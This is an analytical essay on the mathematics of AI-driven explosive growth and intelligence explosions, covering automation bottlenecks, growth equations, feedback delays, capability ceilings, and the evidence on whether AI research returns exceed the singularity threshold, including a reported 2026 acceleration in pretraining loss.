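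In the first version, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Whether growth explodes while the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero depends on a loop gain, as it did in the model by Aghion and colleagues:

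Φ = r[p + mα/(1 − α)]

A 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas makes people p percent better at their tasks and machines m percent better at theirs. Capital's share of income, α, settles at about 0.36. With p = 0.5, Φ is about 0.95 in the first version (m = 4.13) and about 2.06 in the second (m = 9.96).

With Φ = 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, X would become infinite after 23 years under the equation dX/dt = aX^Φ. The simulated economy takes about 40 years because it must first automate the weak links, so bottlenecks delay the explosion by less than 20 years in this version.

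The first version is very close to the boundary. When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year at Φ = 0.95 and 9 percent at Φ = 0.9. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for calculating Φ from the data:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − ε)] / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At x = 1.7 percent and ε = 0.3, this comes to 0.98. At ε = 0.5, with the same x, it comes to 1.3, and growth would explode. The forecast of slow growth in this century is less sensitive than the forecast of what happens after it, since the economy needs a long time to move away from 2 percent in either case.

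Critics have mostly disputed the assumed pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) discusses a version of the paper whose fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

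### The race between automation and bottlenecks

A simple case shows how fast automation has to be. Suppose machines are already so productive that only the human tasks limit output, and let h be the share of tasks that people do. If people are equally good at all of them, output per person is proportional to

h^(−1/(1−ε))

At ε = 0.5, halving h makes output four times as large, because half of the bottlenecks disappear and twice as many people can work on each remaining one.

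If machines take over a constant share x of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows at the constant rate x/(1 − ε). With x = 1.7 percent and ε = 0.3, growth is 2.4 percent a year, close to the historical US rate. Growth of 30 percent a year would require x = 21 percent. Growth keeps accelerating only if x keeps rising, and output can become infinite at a finite date only if h reaches zero by that date.

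Davidson and colleagues reply to the bottleneck argument by saying that an explosion can still occur if automation is fast enough, and the formula for output per person shows why. If every 1 percent increase in AI labour reduces h by 0.25 percent, then at ε = 0.5 it raises output by 0.5 percent, exactly as in a Cobb–Douglas economy where AI does half of the tasks. The exponent on AI labour stays constant as AI labour grows, so the loops can produce an explosion under the same kind of condition as before.

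The reply is correct as a conditional statement, but it needs a reason to expect the last human tasks to keep being automated that quickly. Davidson and colleagues' simulations, which produce singularities within 6 to 16 years, cannot provide one because they fix the automated share in advance. Assuming that h falls by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in AI labour would also be a choice of functional form, much like setting ε = 1.

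Jones and Tonetti go further towards an explanation, because firms in their model automate tasks in response to costs. How quickly they respond depends on a curve that shows how much worse machines are at each successive task. Jones and Tonetti fit the curve to data for 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, when machines did at most 81 percent of tasks, but the explosion depends on the part of the curve beyond that.

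### Automation driven by data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive the pace of automation from the data that an economy produces. Whenever someone performs a task, whether a person or a machine, the work leaves a record that developers can use to train AI. A machine's productivity at task i is

f_i D_i^η

where D_i is the data accumulated on the task, f_i measures how useful the data are, and η is between 0 and 1, so returns to data diminish. People's productivity stays constant.

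With a fixed stock of capital, machines eventually take over practically every task if ε is below 1. If they stopped at 90 percent, people would still be doing the other tasks and generating data on them, which would make machines ever more productive at those tasks. Farboodi and colleagues write that labour in this economy "trains its own replacement". The abundance of automated output would also make capital cheap relative to labour. Sooner or later, a machine would be the cheaper choice for the next task.

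Low substitutability therefore speeds up automation here, because the economy can't do without the tasks on which data are scarce. Automation can stop before it reaches every task if ε is above 1/η, tasks differ enough, and data on one task are of no use for another. This happens because producers concentrate capital on the tasks that machines already do well.

But with fixed capital, automation is much too slow for an explosion. The human share of tasks falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)). At η = 0.2, the share falls to half its year-10 level by year 160 and doesn't halve again until year 2,560. The rate x tends to zero, and so does growth.

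Letting people invest in capital reverses the result. Once machines do essentially everything, and if all tasks are alike, output is D^η K. Data accumulate with output, and so does capital when people invest a fixed share s of output. If wear and tear is negligible, D and K eventually grow in proportion, which gives

dK/dt = a constant × K^(1+η)

This is Solow's equation from 1994, with η in place of his small number h. With a capital–output ratio of 3, an investment share of 20 percent and η = 0.2, output becomes infinite 75 years after full automation by his formula. Farboodi and colleagues prove a more general result, in which households choose how much to save and capital wears out. They obtain a finite-time singularity even with ε below 1 and steeply diminishing returns to data.

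Each part of this exponent comes from a mechanism, unlike the exponent in Solow's example. The 1 comes from machines doing all the work, and the η comes from data. Full automation is also a result of the model, and it occurs for any ε below 1.

The singularity still depends heavily on two assumptions. Machines' productivity must rise without limit as data accumulate, and data must be at least somewhat useful for every task. Farboodi and colleagues motivate the first with scaling laws, which describe how the errors of AI models fall as a power of the amount of training data, but they call the step from errors to economic productivity a substantial assumption. The laws come from finite amounts of data, and after many recordings of a machine doing the same job, further recordings may add little new information. If productivity levelled off, machines could still take over every task, but the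 term D^η would stop growing and the singularity would disappear.

### The last few percent

If people always do 3 percent of tasks, and ε is below 1, output per person eventually grows only as fast as people improve at those tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do every task, however, output depends on capital alone and growth explodes as machines improve.

Even so, nearly full automation can make an economy much richer. By the formula for abundant machines, reducing the human share of tasks from 19 to 3 percent at ε = 0.3 raises output per person about 14-fold. An economy that made this transition quickly could grow by 30 percent a year for ten years before the remaining bottlenecks slowed it, which is explosive growth by the weaker definition. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that rapid automation could cause a large surge in output, even if it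 proved temporary. Charles Jones (2026) stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come late, since most of the weak links have to be removed first.

A bottleneck is permanent only if machines cannot do the task at any price. Firms will eventually use even a robot that needs 1,000 times as much capital as other machines do to replace one worker, as capital becomes abundant and wages rise relative to its cost. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten, calming an elderly patient with dementia at night and playing professional sport. Sports spectators want to watch people, so even a robot that plays better may never be a substitute.

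Past automation gives little guidance about such tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases: people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task by a finite date. The historical data fit all three, so the cases are assumptions. If machines improve at the pace of the whole business sector, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

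## Does the explosion survive other growth equations and slow feedback?

Even when machines can do every task, the models reach a singularity only under two further assumptions. The first is that progress follows a power law, so each doubling of technology changes the speed of research by the same factor. The second is that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord changes these assumptions one at a time. Under either change, growth still tends to be faster than exponential, but it often no longer reaches a singularity.

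### A test for any growth equation

Let the yearly gain in technology be any function of its level:

dA/dt = f(A)

At a level where A rises by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA / f(A)

A becomes infinite at date T if T is finite, and never does if the integral grows without limit. f(A) must also stay positive as A rises, because A stops growing wherever f(A) is zero. For f(A) = aA^φ, the test gives the familiar condition φ > 1. Mathematicians call this test Osgood's criterion. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses it to distinguish AI capability that becomes infinite at a finite date from capability that outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

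A takes a finite time to reach any finite level, so whether it becomes infinite in finite time depends only on how f behaves at arbitrarily large values of A. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a year until it reaches 10^30, after which growth speeds up as it does at φ = 1.1. The singularity comes after almost 4,000 years. If A instead follows dA/dt = 0.02A² up to 10^30 and then gains the same amount every year, it reaches 10^30 within 50 years but never becomes infinite. The second case is far more worrying for anyone planning for the next century, even though it has no singularity.

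### Between exponential growth and a singularity

With a power law, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other functions break this link. Take f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The time needed to climb from A₀ to A is

log log A − log log A₀

Log log A rises very slowly, reaching only 5.4 when A is 10^100, but it has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. The growth rate of A equals log A, so log A grows exponentially and A grows double exponentially.

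Squaring the logarithm changes the answer. For f(A) = A(log A)², the climb takes

1/log A₀ − 1/log A

which never exceeds 1/log A₀, so A becomes infinite at that date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out both cases two decades before Ord, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He uses 1 + log A in place of log A so that A can start at 1. If growth begins at 2 percent a year, his solution for A is exp(e^(0.02t) − 1) with one factor of 1 + log A, and exp(0.02t/(1 − 0.02t)) when that factor is squared.

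| Yearly gain in A | Year 25 | Year 49 | Year 200 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02A | 1.65 | 2.66 | 55 | never |
| 0.02A^1.1 | 1.67 | 2.80 | 165 | year 500 |
| 0.02A(1 + log A) | 1.91 | 5.28 | 2 × 10^23 | never |
| 0.02A(1 + log A)² | 2.72 | 2 × 10^21 | infinite | year 50 |

Double exponential growth is still very fast. In the table, it stays ahead of the power law with φ = 1.1 for almost all of the 500 years, and the power law catches up only in the last fraction of a second before its singularity.

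In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to the world's computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If knowledge both makes each computer faster and increases the number of computers, computing power rises with the square of knowledge and there is a singularity. Moravec was surprised to find that singularities begin somewhere between these two cases, where he had expected growth to be well behaved. In 2003 he found that knowledge grows triple exponentially if computing power is proportional to knowledge times its logarithm times the logarithm of that logarithm. Multiplying by another nested logarithm gives quadruple exponential growth, and the pattern continues. None of these equations has a singularity, but raising the last factor in any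 of them to a power slightly above 1 creates one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred double exponential growth, and gave two derivations of it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In one, knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to the product of W and the resources that society spends on computing, and he assumes that those resources grow exponentially. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asks why the resources should not grow with knowledge. If they did, even weakly, the singularity would return. For example, resources proportional to W^0.1 would make dW/dt proportional to W^1.1.

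Kurzweil's other derivation is the equation

dW/dt = W + W log W

which has the same form as the third row of the table. He explained the logarithm as a network effect, arguing that when the Internet doubles in size its value to each user rises but does not double. This is a claim about the value of a network to its users, and it needs a further argument to become a claim about the speed of research.

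He rejected powers above 1 because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But a finite world cannot sustain double exponential growth for long either, so the objection applies to both equations. Sandberg finds that growth economists, similarly, often choose an equation for knowledge because it rules out explosions. He quotes a paper that calls a path plausible only if knowledge neither becomes infinite at a future date nor was zero at a past one. In a power law, φ above 1 fails the first requirement and φ below 1 fails the second, so only the knife-edge φ = 1 meets both. The exponent is then chosen for the outcome it produces, as in Lucas's equation for skill.

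### How narrow the middle zone is

Whether explosive growth without a singularity looks like a freak result depends on which functions one considers. Among power laws it never occurs. Now consider the family

dA/dt = aA(log A)^q

If ℓ is log A, this becomes dℓ/dt = aℓ^q, which is the power-law equation again, with q as the exponent. A grows exponentially at q = 0 and reaches a singularity if q is above 1. For every q above 0 and up to 1, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite. At q = ½, for instance, the growth rate rises by the same amount each period. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year.

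In this family, however, the exponent on A itself is exactly 1. If f(A) is A^1.01 log A, there is a singularity, and if it is A^0.99 log A, growth eventually fades. Ord accepts that the zone is narrow and that any tendency for ideas to become harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate one another's work, could easily push an economy out of it.

The zone is narrow only in the limit as A goes to infinity, though, because A may have to become very large before the growth rate starts to fall. With A^0.99 log A, the growth rate keeps rising until A reaches about 10^43. If A starts where log A is 1, growth by then is about 37 times as fast as at the start. No real technology is likely to improve by a factor of 10^43, so growth would look explosive over any range that matters.

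Ord also describes how A log A could arise without anyone picking it for its consequences. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because having more colleagues gives them more people to learn from. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. This mechanism is possible, but he offers no evidence that the benefit from colleagues grows as a logarithm rather than as a small power such as A^0.05, which would produce a singularity. He regards the zone as little more than a footnote until one accounts for the time each improvement takes.

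### Improvements that arrive in rounds

In a differential equation, a better AI system contributes to research immediately, and so do the results of that research. In practice, somebody has to design, build, train and test a new system before it can help with the next. Ord compares this delay to the feedback from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of a tenth of a second. The steps in AI development may take months or years.

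He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. If every round takes one year, the equation for growth becomes

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where n counts the rounds. Let f(A) be A² and let A start at 1. The differential equation dA/dt = A² becomes infinite after exactly one year. With yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in year 5. This is roughly double exponential growth, and it never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. No choice of f can change that.

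A fixed delay prevents a singularity even though real laboratories don't work in step and some improvement may arrive every day. Suppose the speed of research today depends on the AI systems of three months ago. Progress over the next three months then depends only on systems that already exist, whose capabilities are finite, so A is still finite at the end of that period. The same reasoning applies to every later three-month period.

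A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the gain from it. Ord's singularity theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the rounds take a finite total time and their total gain is infinite, they all finish by some fixed date and carry A past every level. Both conditions are needed, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date if the total time is infinite, and even infinitely many rounds cannot lift A above a fixed level if the total gain is finite.

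Ord illustrates the theorem with an idea from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that AI systems do the work of making computers faster, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The gains are also unlimited, because speed doubles each round. Both conditions hold, so the singularity comes after four years. By the twentieth round, however, researchers would have about two minutes to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and put them to work.

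In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff himself used continuous equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI. Both c and x start at 1, and the constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years if c stays at 1. Eliminating x leaves an equation with c² on the right-hand side, so c becomes infinite, after about 11 years if yearly spending would at first buy AI equal to a tenth of the human community. Solomonoff could ignore the length of a round because his equations let each improvement in computing take effect immediately.

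Moravec showed that speed need not double every round. With a first round of two years, machines whose speed rises with the square of the round number give a total of

2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 3.3 years

If speed rises only in proportion to the round number, the total time is 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) years, which grows without limit, so there would be no singularity. A million rounds would take about 29 years.

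The size of the gains matters surprisingly little to the theorem. Ord compares two loops. Suppose the first round of each takes one year. In one loop, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after a year, 8 after 18 months and 2,048 after 22 months. Three months later it has more than 600 digits, but the rounds shorten too slowly for a singularity. In the other loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 101 years, although A has gained only 100 by year 64. The theorem correctly identifies which loop has a singularity, but anyone using it to judge which loop is more dangerous would choose the wrong one.

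### Whether rounds can keep getting shorter

Training runs are the obvious obstacle to ever shorter rounds of software improvement. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts the time needed to train a leading model at about three months and argues that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it. It starts from a rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times before its growth rate doubles, which corresponds to φ = 1.2. Developers could use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The growth rate would then double after every six doublings instead of five, which lowers φ to about 1.17. By this reasoning, retraining can bring φ closer to 1 but never below it.

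The delay is larger if the explosion starts suddenly. In a spreadsheet model, the time to infinity rises from about 5 months to 16 if the first fully automated researchers took 100 days to train, and to about 10 months if they took 30 days. Both versions reach infinity only because training runs can get shorter without limit. Forethought notes that developers must also be able to spread the computation over enough chips at the same time, and that retraining could slow the explosion much more if they cannot.

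Ord expects generation times to stop falling at some minimum. The fastest feedback loops tend to have the least room for improvement. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines may take decades, and improving the way a model is trained may take months. An AI agent can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability, so the gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved.

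Suppose that no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. Rounds of 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months make computers 32 times as fast after almost four years. If rounds could keep getting shorter, computer speed would become infinite about six weeks later. With the one-month minimum, it instead doubles every month from then on, or rises about 4,000-fold a year, which is exponential growth at a much faster rate than at the start. If each round added a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage, A would eventually grow linearly, by 12 units a year instead of one unit every two years.

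Ord finds constant percentage gains plausible, but they are a separate assumption. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, D, to the equation for AI that improves its own software, and get faster growth than Ord does. With their illustrative exponents, which make r about 1.39, and an initial growth rate that would double efficiency in four and a half months, the solution without a delay becomes infinite after about 17 months. They prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, but growth is still double exponential, because log A is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D. With a three-month delay, the number of digits in A would grow almost fourfold a year.

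Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same limit in a different way. He asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. His criterion compares how much AI speeds up research with how fast further progress gets harder, and with constant exponents it reduces to r > 1. The length of the cycle doesn't affect this criterion, but it does limit the speed of the explosion, because the growth rate of log A can never exceed log r divided by the length of the cycle. More chips and researchers bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it.

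A delay therefore leaves the threshold unchanged but alters what happens above it. The practical effect depends on the length of the delay, D. If D were one day, log A would still rise by 39 percent a day in the long run, which would soon be indistinguishable from a singularity. If D were ten years, because each round required new chip factories, even the growth before the limit would be slow enough for people to observe.

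Growth of 30 percent a year, the weaker sense of explosive growth, does not require short feedback rounds. If an automated factory took a year to build another like itself, and nothing wore out, the number of factories could double every year. The delays that rule out a singularity therefore do not rule out Erdil and Besiroglu's economic forecasts.

### Ceilings on capability

Technology may also run out of room to improve, in which case A follows the hyperbola closely for a while and then levels off towards a ceiling. A limit on the yearly gain in A would eventually make its growth linear, and a limit on its growth rate would eventually make it exponential.

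Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens each round of improvement, returns to exponential at a higher rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

He warns against assuming that growth would stop only at the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack information that people have never written down. If an explosion stopped at one of these lower limits, AI systems would still be far from all-knowing.

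How long growth accelerates depends on how progress slows on the way to the ceiling, as well as on how high the ceiling is. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale and lets progress get steadily harder as it approaches a limit, so the advantage of feedback over rising difficulty shrinks linearly on that scale from the start. If the limit is a millionfold improvement, delays are short, and the ratio that corresponds to r starts at 1.39, growth stops accelerating before AI has improved 50-fold. If the ratio starts at 2, growth accelerates until AI is 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. The explosion could last much longer if the ceiling had no effect until AI came close to it, and nobody knows which kind of ceiling is more realistic. Burtsev also points out that a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit.

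In the forecasting model of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), the distance to the limits of software is one of the main parameters, alongside the returns to research.

Some ceilings follow from physics. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3 × 10^29 bits a second, however good its chips were. They translate limits on power, cooling and communication into caps on how fast AI can improve, and propose that operators could deliberately impose lower caps. But a cap on computation limits capability only if algorithms are limited too, because better algorithms might keep getting more out of the same number of operations.

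### What is left when the infinity goes

Most people who build these models would accept these objections to the infinity. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that counting on technologies nobody had yet discovered was only faith based on past performance. He still thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community within those 11 years was very likely.

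Sandberg compares growth models to theories of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's equations both contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying but still use it elsewhere. He thinks a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits ordinary growth, past and present, than on what it does near the singularity.

That is a fair defence of the models, but it makes their forecasts depend on when the equation stops holding, which can't be worked out from the equation itself. If a model fails with 1 percent of the time to its singularity remaining, A has already grown from 1 to 100 if φ is 2, and from 1 to 10^20 if φ is 1.1. Von Foerster's population curve, for example, left out the generation time, and by the end of 2025 its doubling time was shorter than a pregnancy. Sandberg describes how the physicist Sergei Kapitza kept the basic equation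 but allowed for the time people need to reproduce. This removed the singularity, and the revised model put the turning point in population growth around 2000.

Ord thinks faster progress would still be worrying without a singularity. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. Safety research might not speed up as much, and the public and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem with one generation of AI systems before the next arrived.

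## Can measurement show which side of the boundary AI research is on?

When AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, growth explodes if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues take r to be about 1, but estimates fall on both sides. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish is 0.825. The working paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. It also cites an estimate with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

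Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that interval and found a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, and software efficiency starts out doubling about every four and a half months, the wait for the singularity has a median of 17 months, a 15 percent chance of exceeding five years and a 7 percent chance of exceeding ten. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, since nothing in the calculation supports the interval.

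The central value of r depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1.40, doubling research input multiplies the yearly output of ideas by 2.6, whereas growth economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ at or below 1. Assuming λ = 1, with β still at 1.01, would give an r of 0.99 and move the estimate across the boundary, though a study that fixed λ at 1 might also arrive at a different β.

### How precise an estimate would have to be

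Suppose AI does all the research on software, β is 1 and efficiency starts out tripling every year. The equation is then dA/dt = aA^r, and efficiency follows these paths:

| Year | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 80 | 243 | 2,890 |
| 10 | 1,657 | 59,049 | infinite |

After one year, the first and third paths differ by only 13 percent, even though growth on the first eventually fades and the third reaches a singularity shortly after year nine.

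Until AI does all the research, economists have to infer r from past data by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research input. If input triples every year, efficiency should grow 2.7-fold a year at r = 0.9 and 3.3-fold at r = 1.1. Economists therefore need to know both quantities to within a few percent, but people disagree even about what counts as research input.

If r is really 1.1, a 90 percent interval that just excludes 1 would run from 1.00 to about 1.21. That is less than a sixth as wide as the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so this precision would require at least 30 times as much independent data. More data would not correct a mistaken assumption about λ.

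Feedback from chips and the wider economy makes the exact value of r for software matter less, but forecasters then have to measure the returns to hardware research and the share of tasks AI performs, which are also uncertain.

### Evidence from a limited range

Without an assumption about the shape of the growth equation, even a perfect measurement of today's returns could neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out. Ord points out that whether one occurs depends on the equation at every future level of technology, while a measurement covers only a finite range.

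For example, let software improve through two kinds of research:

dA/dt = a(A^0.9 + 0.001A^1.5)

At A = 1, the second kind contributes a thousandth of all progress, and the measured exponent is 0.90. The measured exponent stays below 1 until software is about 6,800 times as efficient as at the start, but the second kind eventually dominates and A becomes infinite in finite time. Similarly, a small negative term could stop growth that now looks explosive.

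Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests looking at how the exponent has been changing and at how far and how fast developers can shorten each round of improvement. Governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main stages of training.

### Scales of capability

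Software efficiency has a natural unit, because doubling it lets the same chips do twice the work, but intelligence does not. Ord shows that the choice of scale can therefore decide whether progress in intelligence looks faster than exponential. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year can correctly be described as improving linearly, on the Elo scale, or exponentially, because its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78 percent a year.

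Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether growth is exponential but the same conclusion about whether there is a singularity.

That agreement ends when one scale has a maximum. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by 2 percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in year five. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, with φ = 2, but the infinite value means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

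Ord thinks the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, has a similar weakness. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

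### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to recognise an explosion under conditions far better than any real observer will have. In this version of their random model, each improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor. The observer sees every improvement and knows their initial arrival rate. She also knows that growth is either steadily exponential (r = 1) or explosive, with r at about 1.39. She must choose between the two once, with at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever is true.

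If the explosion is real, these are the results:

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Efficiency by then | Average time to decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

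Small improvements give an earlier warning because there are more intervals between them to measure. If progress comes in a few large jumps, a short gap between two of them could easily be luck.

The observer needs roughly 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements, where ℓ is the proportional increase in the arrival rate that each improvement causes. As r approaches 1, ℓ approaches zero and the number needed rises. At r = 1.1 with β = 1, she would need about 320 improvements of 1 percent each, which would take about 18 months instead of 6.6. If every improvement doubled efficiency, she would need about 20, by which time software would be a million times as efficient as at the start. But an explosion is slower close to the boundary, so she would still have more time left than in the corresponding rows of the table.

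A real observer would not know r in advance. Li and colleagues prove that if r could be any value above 1, no fixed number of observations is enough, because some values are always too close to 1 to distinguish from it. Not knowing the starting rate would probably raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 percent, although they have not proved this figure. Their test also assumes that acceleration begins with the first observation. Outsiders see only occasional model releases and test scores, and have to work out both whether a change happened and when it began.

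Even if researchers recognised that an explosion was coming, its date would remain uncertain. With r known to be 1.39 and improvements that each double efficiency, the wait from the start averages 19 months, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 9.7 and 31.9 months. This uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, which averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. To have a 95 percent chance of completing a twelve-month response before the explosion, a government would have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In the example it is 4.5 months at the start, so even a government that began then would have less than a 95 percent chance of finishing in time.

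### A sevenfold acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seemed to show AI progress accelerating sharply. A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, which follows, developers reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposed pretraining loss, or the equivalent measure perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards.

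Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Two straight lines fitted to the data meet in February 2026. Before that date, loss fell by 0.022 per year. After it, loss fell by 0.156 per year, about seven times as fast. By those slopes, loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. Standard scaling laws imply the opposite, that each further increase in computing power reduces loss by less.

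The break shows that progress became faster, but r determines what happens to the rate afterwards. If AI tools suddenly made software research seven times as productive, efficiency would grow seven times as fast, whatever the value of r. If AI then does all the research and β is 1, a further tenfold improvement in efficiency raises the growth rate by 26 percent at r = 1.1 and lowers it by 21 percent at r = 0.9. If the tools never improve again and people still direct a fixed amount of research, growth fades much faster. A straight line has a constant slope, so one fitted to the months after February measures the size of the jump but cannot show whether the rate is still rising.

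The jump could also have a mundane cause, delayed gains. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have made further quick gains with the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks any other has to be better. Spreading the loss reduction since February over those nine months and the two years before them gives about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier slope instead of seven times, so delayed gains could account for much of the break.

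Broader measures of capability also look more like a single increase in the rate of progress than continuing acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's trend was close to a straight line before and after the change, which suggests that Anthropic may have adopted the same advance later.

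The research group Epoch AI compared several kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. On three of them, two straight lines predicted held-out data best, the steeper one starting around when reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line did best, with no acceleration. These results count against a strong hyperbola over the period but not against a weak one, which would look almost straight.

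### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) replies to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit on AI progress, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149.

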